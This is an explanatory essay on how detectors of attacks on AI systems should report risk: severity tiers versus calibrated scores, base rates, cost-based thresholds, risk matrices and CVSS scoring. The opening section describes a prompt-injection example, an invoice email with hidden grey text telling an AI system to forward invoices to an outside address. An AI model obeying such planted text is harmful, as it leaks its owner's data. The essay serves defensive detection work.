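# Severity tiers and continuous risk scores for detecting attacks on AI systems

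## Tiers, scores and the decisions they feed

A detector for attacks on AI systems is a program, often itself an AI model, that inspects what another AI system reads, writes or is about to do for signs that someone is trying to subvert that system. It might look for prompt injection, where an attacker hides an instruction in text the system will read, to divert it from its task. Or it might look for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. The detector passes its finding to a security analyst, a program that allows or blocks messages, or another AI agent to act on. Some detectors report a tier, which is one of a few ordered categories such as low, medium, high and critical. Others report a risk score, which is a number on a fine scale, and some only specify an action to take.

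A detector scans an email before an AI assistant reads it. The email contains an ordinary invoice from a supplier and, below it, an instruction in pale grey type for any AI system processing the message to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The detector could report a severity tier ("high"), a risk score (0.83) or a decision ("hold for review").

"High" could describe either the chance that the email is an attack or the damage it would do if it worked. The 0.83 may look more exact than it is. A risk score need not be a probability, and nobody can tell from the number alone whether 83 in 100 such emails are attacks. "Hold for review" is an action category that is easy to follow, but whoever configured it had to decide in advance how bad a leak would be and what a reviewer's time is worth. The assistant's owner might disagree with both judgments.

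### Likelihood, severity and confidence

Likelihood is the probability that the email is an attack. Severity is how much harm the attack would do if it succeeded. This depends on the assistant at least as much as on the email. The grey line is dangerous if the assistant can send mail, but nearly harmless if it can only write summaries.

The detector's confidence is how well supported its likelihood estimate is. A detector might put one email at 0.5 because its training data contained thousands like it and half were attacks, and another at 0.5 because the text is in a language missing from that data, so it has no relevant evidence. More evidence would barely change the first estimate but could change the second a great deal. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) makes much the same distinction between uncertainty that remains even when the odds are known exactly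 and uncertainty from having too little data to know the odds.

US intelligence agencies must report likelihood and confidence separately. *Analytic Standards*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates those agencies, ties likelihood words to numerical ranges ("very likely" means 80–95%) and forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence. An analyst reporting on a suspicious email would write that it is very likely an attack, then say in a separate sentence how solid the basis for that judgement is.

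Security products use the word "severity" more loosely, and an analyst who handles alerts from both Microsoft Defender for Cloud and Defender for Endpoint will see it used on two different scales. Microsoft's *Understand security alerts* explains that severity in Defender for Cloud reflects the level of confidence in the finding and in the malicious intent behind it, rather than harm, which the word normally refers to. A "High" rating there means a high probability that a resource is compromised. In Defender for Endpoint, which watches individual devices, severity refers to damage, so malware that the antivirus stopped before it infected the device is rated only "Informational".

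Alerts about AI systems have the same problem. In Microsoft's list of alerts for AI applications, the alert for credentials in a model's response has "Medium" severity, although Microsoft warns in the same entry that the consequences can be severe. A reader could take "Medium" to mean moderately likely or moderately harmful. The two can be scored separately, as in Google's *DTM Alert Severity Definitions and Examples*. There, a confidence score estimates whether an alert is malicious and removes the obvious noise, and a severity model then sorts the remaining alerts by potential impact.

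### Calibration and ranking

A stated likelihood is useful as a number only if it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the event happens. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecast, where it should rain on 20% of the days given a 20% chance of rain. In symbols, E[y | p] = p, where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an attack detector is calibrated, about 80% of the items it scores 0.8 are attacks.

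No real detector manages this exactly, so testers measure how far off it is. The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE), which Guo and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, adopted as their main yardstick for neural networks. The tester sorts items into bins by score, compares the average score in each bin with the share of items there that were attacks, and averages the gaps. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives the standard form, which weights each bin by its share of all items. Written for an attack detector, it is

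ECE = Σ (nᵢ / N) × |aᵢ − sᵢ|

where nᵢ is the number of items in bin i, N the total, aᵢ the share of attacks in the bin and sᵢ its average score.

Suppose a tester has 1,000 labelled emails. The lowest bin has 800 emails with an average score of 0.05, and 2% of them are attacks. The middle bin has 150 emails averaging 0.40, with 20% attacks, and the top bin has 50 averaging 0.90, with 60% attacks. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.30, or about 0.07. The ECE is low even though the average score is 0.30 too high in the top bin, where someone is most likely to act on it. For risk-averse uses, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* points to the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin and is 0.30 in this example.

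Bairaktari and colleagues point out a second weakness of ECE, which is that it can jump when exact scores barely change. If a detector gives every email 0.5 and half are attacks, its ECE is zero. If the attacks then score 0.501 and the harmless emails 0.499, the ECE rises to about 0.5, because every email scored 0.501 is an attack and none scored 0.499 is. Yet for most purposes the detector has improved. Very fine scores are also hard to test, because each value may occur only once in the sample. Bairaktari and colleagues describe a remedy in which both the tester and the receiver round the scores, with the number of bins growing roughly as the cube root of the sample size. By that rule, a thousand labelled emails support about ten bins. A team with little labelled data therefore has a reason to use a fairly coarse scale whether or not people read the scores, because it has no good way to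 check the second decimal place.

Calibration is also different from the ability to tell attacks from harmless items. The standard measure of that ability is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless item, with ties counting half, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that any rescaling that strictly preserves the order of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged. For example, dividing every score by ten would turn the email's 0.83 into 0.083 without changing AUROC, but it would badly mislead anyone who reads the scores as probabilities.

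A predictor can also be perfectly calibrated and useless. Simeone gives the example of one that ignores its input and always reports the base rate, the share of all items that are positive. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) states: "Discrimination is the hard part. Calibration is the fixable part." A team with labelled data can improve calibration by rescaling a detector's scores afterwards, but no order-preserving rescaling will improve the ranking. The team may not have made this correction, however. The medical-statistics article *Calibration* reports that systematic reviews have found researchers assess calibration far less often than discrimination, and warns that risk estimates can be systematically too high for everyone even when the ranking is good.

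### Base rates

If attacks are rare, most of a detector's flags can be wrong even when it catches 99% of attacks and flags only 1% of harmless items. Suppose one email in 1,000 is an attack and the detector checks 100,000 emails. It flags 99 of the 100 attacks and 999 of the 99,900 harmless emails, so 99 of its 1,098 flags are right, or about 9%.

Axelsson made this argument about detectors of computer break-ins in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). Axelsson imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. If it caught only 70%, the share of real alarms would fall only to about 58%, because that share depends mostly on the false-positive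 rate. The same is true of the emails. Raising the catch rate from 99% to 100% leaves about 9% of flags right, while cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises that share to about half.

Base rates also change what a calibrated score means. Suppose developers calibrated their detector on a test set in which half the emails were attacks. In that set, a score of 0.83 means the odds that an email is an attack are about 4.9 to 1. In live traffic with one attack per 1,000 emails, the starting odds are 1 to 999 instead of 1 to 1, so the odds for the same email fall to about 4.9 to 999, a probability just under 0.005. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proved the general formula for this conversion. It holds only if the proportion of attacks is all that has changed, and attacks in live traffic still look like those in the test set. Attackers who adapt to the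 detector will break that assumption, so the conversion is best treated as a first correction.

### Thresholds from costs

Elkan's rule is that a receiver with a probability should take the action with the lowest expected cost, even if that sometimes means acting on the less probable possibility. For example, a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate. If the only choices are to allow or to block, and correct decisions cost nothing, the threshold for blocking is the cost of a wrongful block divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed attack. If a wrongful block costs 1 and a missed attack costs 100, the receiver should block anything with an attack probability above 1/101, or about 0.01.

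Besides allowing or blocking an action, most systems can ask a person to review it. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) analyses the same problem for doctors, who can withhold treatment (allow), order a test (review) or treat at once (block). It derives two threshold probabilities of disease. Doctors should withhold treatment below the lower threshold and treat without testing above the upper one. Between the two, a test is worth its risks.

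Suppose the email assistant can make payments and the reviewer is always right. Assign a loss of 100 to a missed attack, 1 to a wrongful block and 0.5 to a review. For an email with probability p of being an attack, the expected loss is 100p if it is allowed, 1 − p if it is blocked and 0.5 if it is reviewed. Allowing is better than review when 100p < 0.5, or p < 0.005, and blocking is better than review when 1 − p < 0.5, or p > 0.5. Between those two thresholds, the email should go to review.

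For the payments assistant, three tiers with cutoffs at 0.005 and 0.5 work as well as the exact scores. An email scored 0.4 is much riskier than one scored 0.02, but the right response to both is review.

A second assistant uses the same detector but only writes summaries for a human reader, and a missed attack has a loss of 2. The other losses stay the same. Allowing is now better than review when p is below 0.25, and blocking is still best when p is above 0.5.

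| Probability of attack | Allow: payments assistant | Allow: summariser | Review: either | Block: either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.5 | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

At a score of 0.1, the payments assistant should ask for a review, while the summariser should let the email through, because its expected loss is 0.2 if it allows the email and 0.5 if it asks for a review. The summariser can't make this choice if the detector reports only the tiers built for the payments assistant, because the summariser's own boundary of 0.25 falls inside the middle tier. Suppose that tier holds 100 emails, 80 scored at 0.1 and 20 at 0.4. With the scores, the summariser would allow the 80 and have the 20 reviewed, for a total expected loss of 26. With only the tier, it must treat all 100 alike, for a total expected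 loss of 32 if it allows them or 50 if it has them reviewed. In practice, the added loss from using only tiers depends on how the scores are spread inside the tier.

Base rates also affect these decisions. A flag with no score, from the detector whose flags are right 9% of the time, gives an email a 0.09 probability of being an attack. The payments assistant should send that email for review, because ignoring the flag has an expected loss of 9, compared with 0.5 for a review. For the summariser, the expected loss from ignoring the flag is only 0.18, so it should let every flagged email through, and the flag is no use to it. Scores also need correcting for the base rate in live traffic. The correction lowers a score of 0.83 on the balanced test set, which would clearly suggest blocking, to just under 0.005. Both assistants should let an email with the corrected score through, though it is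 only just below the payments assistant's threshold for review.

So tiers do no harm when their boundaries match the receiver's thresholds, but they lead to worse decisions when receivers differ or when costs change, as they do when the review queue fills up. If a review now costs 0.9, the payments assistant should allow below 0.009 and block above 0.1, which leaves a large part of its old middle tier in the wrong tier. With a score, the receiver only has to move its thresholds.

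The consequences of a decision can also vary from item to item. In Elkan's card example, refusing a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, refusing a legitimate one costs it $20, approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 15%, and a $1,000 payment once it passes about 4%, so no single likelihood threshold suits both. The practical reason to report likelihood and severity separately is that an item's severity helps set the threshold its likelihood has to pass.

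A vendor rarely knows its customers' costs. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster serving agents whose payoffs it doesn't know. The paper proves that if the forecasts are well calibrated, then over many rounds no agent who acts on them does appreciably worse, on average, than it would have done by acting on the base rate alone. Tuning the forecasts to a single accuracy score doesn't guarantee this. The guarantee is modest, and calibration is sufficient but not strictly necessary for it. Still, the result favours calibrated scores when a detector serves many customers whose costs are unknown.

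Tiers also have some theoretical support. Simeone shows that a receiver minimising its average cost needs the full probability, but a risk-averse receiver, which cares about the outcome it can guarantee with, say, 99% certainty, can do just as well with a set of possibilities that contains the truth at least 99% of the time. When an email is either an attack or harmless, the only useful sets are "harmless", "attack" and "could be either", which correspond to three tiers with boundaries at probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99. These boundaries still depend on how much certainty the receiver requires, so a receiver that demanded 99.9% would need different ones.

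Assuming a perfect reviewer is generous. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains how both of Pauker and Kassirer's thresholds shift with the accuracy of the test. If the payments assistant's reviewer misses 5% of attacks and never blocks a harmless email, a review costs 0.5 + 5p. The lower threshold hardly moves, but the upper one drops from 0.5 to about 0.08, because above that probability a review, including the attacks it misses, costs more on average than blocking. A tier boundary at 0.5, which is correct for a perfect reviewer, would send many emails to review that the assistant should block.

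All of these thresholds also assume calibrated scores. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) distinguishes acting when the score passes the threshold from acting when the true frequency of attacks at that score passes it. The two rules agree if the scores are calibrated, but whether actual prompt-injection detectors are calibrated has to be measured. *Forecast Skill Is Not Decision Skill* (2025) argues that calibration matters most where the best action changes. A detector that reports 0.9 for emails whose true probability of being attacks is 0.7 harms neither assistant, since both would block the emails at either value. A detector that reports 0.004 when the true probability is 0.01 is off by far less, but the payments assistant will let those emails through at an expected loss of 1 each, twice the loss from a review.

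## What is lost when probabilities are rounded into levels

### Rounding a tournament's forecasts

People who design tiers often can't match them to the receivers' thresholds. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017) measured how much accuracy is lost by rounding probabilities into coarse levels, regardless of who uses them. It used 888,328 percentage forecasts that 1,832 volunteers made between 2011 and 2015 for the Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The volunteers answered 380 yes-or-no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date.

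Their main measure was the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 60% scores 0.16 if the event happens and 0.36 if it doesn't, so lower is better. They then replaced every forecast with the midpoint of the level it fell into and scored it again. They tried four sets of levels:

- two levels, for phrases like "we assess", which suggest only that something is probably true
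- three levels, for low, moderate and high confidence
- seven equal levels
- the seven unequal levels that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence prescribes, where "remote" covers only 1–5% and "even chance" 45–55%

| Levels | All forecasters: mean rise in error | Median | Top forecasters: mean rise in error | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven unequal | 0.7% | 0.9% | 6.1% | 1.7% |
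| Seven equal | 1.9% | 1.2% | 40.4% | 10.2% |
| Three | 11.8% | 7.3% | 236.1% | 54.7% |
| Two | 31.4% | 22.1% | 562.0% | 141.7% |

The top forecasters, called "superforecasters", are the best 2% in each year. For everyone else, seven levels were nearly as good as percentages. Untrained people working alone lost about 0.5% on average with either seven-level scheme.

The percentages for superforecasters are huge partly because their errors were so small to begin with. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 2% chance and it doesn't happen. The score is 0.0004. With two levels, the forecast becomes 25% and the score 0.0625, about 156 times as large. With seven equal levels, the forecast becomes 7.1% and the score is 13 times the original. With the narrow "remote" level, however, the forecast becomes 3% and the score only a little more than doubles. So where the boundaries fall can matter as much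 as how many levels there are.

Precision did not always help. For forecasts below about 14% or above 86%, rounding to seven equal levels raised the forecasters' error by 3.4% on average but slightly lowered it on the median question. Under a logarithmic score, which heavily penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong, rounding these extreme forecasts improved both average and median accuracy. But the same rounding raised superforecasters' Brier scores, where higher is worse, by an average of 86%. Friedman told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that the gains from precision were especially large for very rare events.

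Most of an attack detector's scores fall at the low end of the scale, because nearly all emails are harmless. On the intelligence scale, an email with a 0.1% chance of being an attack and one with a 4% chance would both be "remote", though the payments assistant described earlier should let the first through and send the second for review. Whether finer scores would help depends on whether the detector reports very small probabilities more like a superforecaster or more like an ordinary forecaster.

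Friedman and colleagues also looked for the smallest number of equal levels at which the loss from rounding was no longer statistically detectable. The average across questions was 6.1, and 42% of questions needed more than seven. In the same analysis for individuals, superforecasters averaged 11.3 levels. These figures are probably too low, since a larger sample would reveal smaller losses. An hour's training in probabilistic reasoning was associated with about 0.65 more levels per person, while education and numeracy had no detectable association after controlling for forecasting skill.

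However, nobody in the tournament used words or levels. The researchers rounded the forecasts afterwards and assumed that a reader would take each level to mean its midpoint. They also measured accuracy rather than decisions, and they accept that moving an estimate from 70% to 80% often doesn't change the decision. But they argue that someone who makes many such decisions will sometimes face one where the difference matters, and can't tell in advance which one.

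### Grids of likelihood and severity

Many organisations round twice, putting a hazard's likelihood into one band and its severity into another, then looking up the combination in a grid called a risk matrix. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes grids that typically have 3 to 8 bands on each axis. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined how well the resulting ratings agree with expected loss, which is likelihood multiplied by the size of the loss.

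Suppose a company rates types of attack by the chance that each succeeds this year and the loss if it does, up to $90,000.

| Chance of success | Loss under $30,000 | Loss $30,000–60,000 | Loss $60,000–90,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2/3 | Low | Medium | High |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Below 1/3 | Low | Low | Low |

The company couldn't do better by choosing the ratings more carefully. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains three conditions that Cox set for a risk matrix. Everything rated high should have a larger expected loss than anything rated low. A small rise in likelihood and severity shouldn't move a hazard directly from low to high. Hazards with equal expected losses should get equal ratings, at least at the top and bottom of the scale. For a three-by-three grid with equal bands, only the pattern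 above meets all three.

The grid ranks some attacks in the wrong order. It gives a low rating to an attack with a 0.9 chance of success and a loss of $27,000, which has an expected loss of $24,300. It gives a medium rating to an attack with a 0.4 chance and a loss of $35,000, so anyone working down the list would deal with that attack first, even though its expected loss is only $14,000.

Changing the top-left cell to medium would replace one ranking error with another. That cell also contains an attack with a 0.9 chance and a loss of $1,000, for an expected loss of $900. This attack would then rank above one with a 0.3 chance and a loss of $85,000, which has an expected loss of $25,500 but is still rated low. These errors occur because combinations of probability and loss with the same expected loss lie along a curve, while the edges of the cells are straight, so the curve has to pass through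 cells with different ratings.

Another problem, which Cox calls range compression, is that hazards of very different sizes get the same rating. In this grid, "low" covers both the $25,500 attack and one with a 0.01 chance of costing $1,000, an expected loss of $10.

The ratings also can't reliably rank most pairs of hazards. In this grid, the labels guarantee which hazard is riskier only when one is rated high and the other low. If likelihood and loss are independent and spread evenly over their ranges, a hazard has a 5/9 chance of being rated low and a 1/9 chance of being rated high, so the order is guaranteed for 2 × 5/9 × 1/9 of pairs, or about 12%. Cox found that typical risk matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of random pairs (for example, less than 10%).

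Real hazards are rarely spread so evenly, which can make a matrix's rankings more or less accurate. If severe attacks are also the likely ones, hazards lie along the diagonal and the ratings put them in the right order. But Eight to Late points out that many situations mix frequent small hazards with rare large ones, and then a matrix can do worse than chance. This happens, for example, on a two-by-two grid with both axes running from 0 to 1 and split at 0.5, if every hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75. A hazard with likelihood 0.6 and severity 0.15 is rated medium, with a product of 0.09, while one with likelihood 0.4 and severity 0.35 is rated low, with a product of 0.14. Every medium hazard has a smaller product than every low one, so a random ranking would be more accurate.

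Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, repeats an example that Cox and colleagues drew from a US military standard. One machine spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both would arguably get the top frequency rating, so the standard would rate the ounce-sized spills medium and the ten-pound spill high. Yet the first machine spills 52.5 pounds a week. The top frequency band has no upper limit, so weekly and hourly spills get the same frequency rating. A detector that rated an AI agent's data leaks this way could similarly underrate an agent that leaks a single record with every request.

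These criticisms assume that expected loss is the right way to rank hazards. A company that a single large loss would bankrupt has good reason to rank rare disasters higher than expected loss alone would justify. The grid would still serve that company poorly, because "low" in the example includes both trivial attacks and fairly likely ones that cost $85,000.

### The case for levels

Julian Talbot (2018) defends risk matrices by arguing that they bring some consistency to priorities and prompt a discussion that can be more useful than the rating itself, though he concedes that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading ratings. That is a good reason to use a matrix in a workshop, but it doesn't apply to a detector that rates thousands of emails without anyone discussing them.

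A more serious defence of rounding is that the numbers may not mean much. Friedman and colleagues quote a question from an intelligence textbook: what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance, apart from the analyst's greater conviction? Raters often can't reproduce such fine distinctions, as people who score software vulnerabilities have found. Mellers, one of Friedman's co-authors, told the US Holocaust Memorial Museum that concerns about false precision "can be real", although rounding made the tournament's forecasts less accurate.

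Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested critics' concerns about numeric probabilities in survey experiments with national security professionals. Contrary to what the critics had feared, decision-makers who received numbers were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information. But when respondents had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers made them more overconfident, especially if they were poor at estimating. The danger of using numbers therefore seems to come more from the people who produce them than from those who read them.

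Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, note that a vague term can cover disagreements among experts and signal that no single figure sums up the evidence. But vague terms also let readers think they have understood each other when they haven't. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean the odds were good.

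Budescu and colleagues tested how people interpret the probability terms used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research. In its reports, "very likely" means a probability above 90%, "likely" above 66%, "unlikely" below 33% and "very unlikely" below 10%. The researchers gave 223 volunteers 13 sentences based on the 2007 report and asked what probability the authors had in mind. One group had no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions. A third group saw the official numerical range printed beside each term, and a fourth saw a narrower range.

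Without printed ranges, 53% of the best estimates fell outside the official definitions. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%, and the median reading of "very unlikely" was 33%, the same as for "unlikely". Printing a range in the sentence reduced the share of estimates outside the definitions to 41%, and the share of people who put some of the terms in the wrong order fell from 64% to 50%. The test's wording may have caused some of the trouble with the negative terms, but it can't explain the misreading of "very likely". The researchers had made four of the six sentences with negative terms by rewriting positive ones, which produced statements such as that it was very unlikely that heat waves "will not continue to become more frequent".

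*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, by Budescu, Por and colleagues, also found that people read the terms as closer to 50% than intended, across 25 samples from 24 countries, in 17 languages. According to Fordham University, where Budescu works, most participants put "very likely" at around 70%, and adding numbers doubled the rate of correct readings for the most extreme terms. Even with the numbers, the news site SciDev.Net reported, only 40% of people gave figures that matched the definitions. Budescu's explanation was that readers' own opinions about the climate had influenced their answers. Similarly, a security analyst who thinks prompt injection is rare could take a "high" rating to mean a lower probability than intended.

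These results suggest that verbal levels are worse than the tournament indicated, because Friedman and colleagues assumed that every reader would read each level as the midpoint of its range. A conventional program doesn't have to interpret "high", because a programmer has already decided what it does with that level.

Budescu and colleagues recommend giving readers both the word and a range whose width matches the evidence. In later advice to the IPCC, Budescu (2016) suggested letting authors narrow a default such as "likely (60–85%)" to "likely (65–75%)" when the data justify it. An attack detector could use such ranges to report confidence separately from likelihood. Of the two emails scored 0.5 in the earlier example, the familiar one might get a range of 45–55% and the one in an unfamiliar language 10–90%.

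Levels can also be calculated from a probability instead of replacing it. *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) proposes a method for public hazard warnings that keeps the risk matrix but calculates the warning level from a probabilistic forecast of the hazard's severity. The method also gives forecasters a consistent way to check the levels against what happens.

### When rounding helps and when it hurts

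The tournament results and the worry about false precision are compatible. If an event's true probability is q and the forecast is s, the expected Brier score is (s − q)² + q(1 − q). Rounding s to r therefore changes the expected score by

(r − q)² − (s − q)²

Suppose a detector scores some emails 0.42 and others 0.58, and a three-level scale rounds them all to 0.5. If 42% of the first group and 58% of the second are attacks, rounding raises the expected Brier score, where lower is better, by 0.0064. If half of each group are attacks and the difference between the scores is noise, rounding lowers it by the same amount. The effect of rounding therefore depends on how much real information the finer scores carried.

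A team can find out what rounding loses by repeating the tournament analysis on its own labelled emails, comparing the errors before and after rounding the scores. It should also compare the losses from the resulting decisions, because the Brier score barely changes with small differences between low scores, even when those differences cross the payments assistant's threshold for review. The test needs far more data at the low end of the scale. By a standard sample-size calculation, about 150 labelled emails at each score give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 42% and 58%. The same chance of detecting a real difference between 0.4% and 1% requires about 3,000 at each score.

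## CVSS and EPSS: a severity score and a probability of exploitation

Security teams can use two public scores to decide which software flaws to patch first. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates how severe a flaw is, from 0.0 to 10.0. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will try to exploit it in the next 30 days. Volunteer groups at FIRST, a non-profit that supports incident response teams, oversee both. A CVSS score is less precise than its decimal place suggests, because it starts as a handful of categories picked by an analyst. EPSS produces a probability, which its makers can check against what attackers do.

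### From eight answers to a 9.8

In CVSS version 3.1, an analyst answers eight multiple-choice questions about a flaw. Four cover how hard the flaw is to exploit: where the attacker has to be, how complex the attack is, what privileges it needs, and whether another person has to do something, such as open a file. The fifth, called Scope, covers whether the damage can spread beyond the flawed component. The last three cover how badly the attack would harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. There are 2,592 possible sets of answers.

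Each answer has a fixed weight, and a formula combines them. Take a flaw in a network device that lets anyone on the internet gain full control of it, with no login and no help from a user. All three kinds of harm are high (weight 0.56 each). The other weights are 0.85 for network access, 0.77 for low complexity, 0.85 for needing no privileges and 0.85 for needing no user. If the damage stays within the device, the calculation is

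Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56)³] = 5.87

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89

Base score = 5.87 + 3.89 = 9.76, rounded up to 9.8

Scores from 0.1 to 3.9 are low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 to 10.0 critical, so this flaw is critical. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) had no critical band for version 2, so it would have rated the flaw high at any score above 7.0.

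About 3.9 of the 9.8 points come from how easy the attack is, not how much harm it does. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023), the current specification, justifies this on the grounds that more potential attackers can reach a flaw over the internet than can touch the device. So "severity" in CVSS includes a little likelihood, though a base score doesn't depend on whether anyone is exploiting the flaw.

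To set the weights in the CVSS formula, FIRST's working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity bands, then adjusted the formula with the consultancy Deloitte until it roughly reproduced those bands. The group accepted scores up to 0.5 outside the intended band. The weights therefore don't come from measurements of damage. *Towards Improving CVSS* (Spring and colleagues, 2018) argued that the formula has no empirical or theoretical justification, an objection cited in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues, 2023).

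Suppose two flaws both give an attacker full control without a login or any action by a user. The first can be exploited over the internet but is complex to exploit, and scores 8.1. The second needs local access but is simple to exploit, and scores 8.4. CVSS gives high complexity a weight of 0.44 and low complexity a weight of 0.77. If the weight for high complexity were 0.54, the first flaw would score 8.6 and rank above the second. An analyst who chooses "high complexity" has judged only that the attack is harder than a "low complexity" one, which is consistent with either weight.

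### Version 4.0 starts from the bands

The working group dropped the Scope question and the old formula in version 4.0, released in November 2023. The questions, including the optional ones about threats and the owner's own systems, now have about 15 million possible sets of answers, known as vectors, but there are still only 101 possible scores. The group mapped the vectors to scores in six steps.

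1. It sorted the vectors into classes of roughly equal severity. The questions fall into groups with a few levels each: three levels for how the attacker gets in, two for complexity and preconditions, five for harm to the flawed system and how much its owner needs that system protected, three for harm to other systems, and three for how far exploitation has got. Multiplying these gives 270 classes.
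2. Experts compared the classes with each other and judged which were more severe.
3. The group treated each comparison as a match and ranked the classes with Elo, the method that ranks chess players. A gap in Elo points predicts how often an expert would call one class more severe than the other.
4. Five members of the group, which has more than 30, marked where in this ranking each band should begin. The group averaged their answers.
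5. An algorithm then squeezed the classes in each band into the scores that the band had available, giving the same score to classes with similar Elo points. The critical band has only 11 scores, while the low band has 39.
6. A small adjustment separates vectors within a class, so that changing any answer changes the score where possible.

The last step is interpolation. The most severe vector in a class gets the class's full score. For any other vector, the calculator measures how far down the class it is in each group of questions, as a fraction of the distance from top to bottom. It multiplies each fraction by the gap between the class's score and that of the next class down, then subtracts the average of these amounts from the full score.

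The CVSS SIG's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* gives a score of 9.3 to a flaw just like the network device's. If a firewall means the attacker has to be on a neighbouring network, the flaw drops into another class and gets 8.7, so one changed answer moves it from critical to high. If the attacker needs local access, the flaw stays in that second class but one step below the top, and interpolation takes off 0.1, for a score of 8.6.

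The decimal score in version 4.0 is built from categories, since the analyst's answers determine a flaw's class and the severity band limits the score that class can have. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the adjustment within a class should be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking, so the gap between 8.7 and 8.6 is too small to base a decision on. Larger gaps don't correspond to fixed amounts of harm either. The Elo points behind the scores reflect how often experts agree about an order, so a score of 9.0 doesn't mean a flaw is twice as harmful as one scored 4.5.

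A team that acts only on the severity band may not need the decimal score. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, publishes decision tables for CVSS version 4.0 that map the categories directly to a band.

### Whether analysts give the same answers

Even a well-built scale is only useful if different people give the same flaw about the same score. Wunder and colleagues surveyed 196 people who used CVSS in their work and had an average of 6.5 years' experience with it. Each person scored four of eight flaws using version 3.1.

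Participants disagreed on basic questions. For a flaw in the Chrome browser, about 70% said the attack came over the network and 30% said it was local. For one in Adobe Acrobat, about 60% chose local and 40% network. In both cases, the malicious file arrives from the internet but does its damage on the victim's computer. The split on Scope was close to 60–40 for every flaw examined. Another flaw let an attacker plant malicious code on a web page that ran whenever someone visited it (stored cross-site scripting). Participants split 58% to 42% on whether that visit counted as user interaction, and the measure of agreement was almost zero.

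Rounding scores to bands hides some disagreements between analysts and makes others look bigger than they are, depending on where the scores fall. Suppose a stored cross-site scripting flaw needs an ordinary account and does limited harm to confidentiality and integrity. Version 3.1 gives it 4.6, 5.4 or 6.4, depending on the answers about Scope and user interaction. All three are medium, so a team that sees only the band wouldn't notice the disagreement. But the network device's score drops from 9.8 to 8.8 if an analyst decides that the attack requires a user to do something, which moves it from critical to high.

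Nine months later, 59 of the participants rescored two of the flaws they had scored, and 68% of them changed the severity band of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 43% fell in a different band. Reporting only the band, without the decimal score, would therefore not have removed the inconsistency.

Years of experience with CVSS made no difference to accuracy, but participants who consulted the documentation while scoring were more accurate. About 30% of participants had never read it. One said they arbitrarily chose "physical access" to lower a score to low, which suggests that some analysts decide on the severity first and then choose answers that produce it.

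These rates probably overstate disagreement in general, because Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experienced users had called troublesome. Version 4.0 also removed Scope, the worst of them. Still, the flaws were common types, and Wunder and colleagues report that in an earlier survey by Holm and Afridi, which used version 2, 38% of ratings differed in severity from those in the national database.

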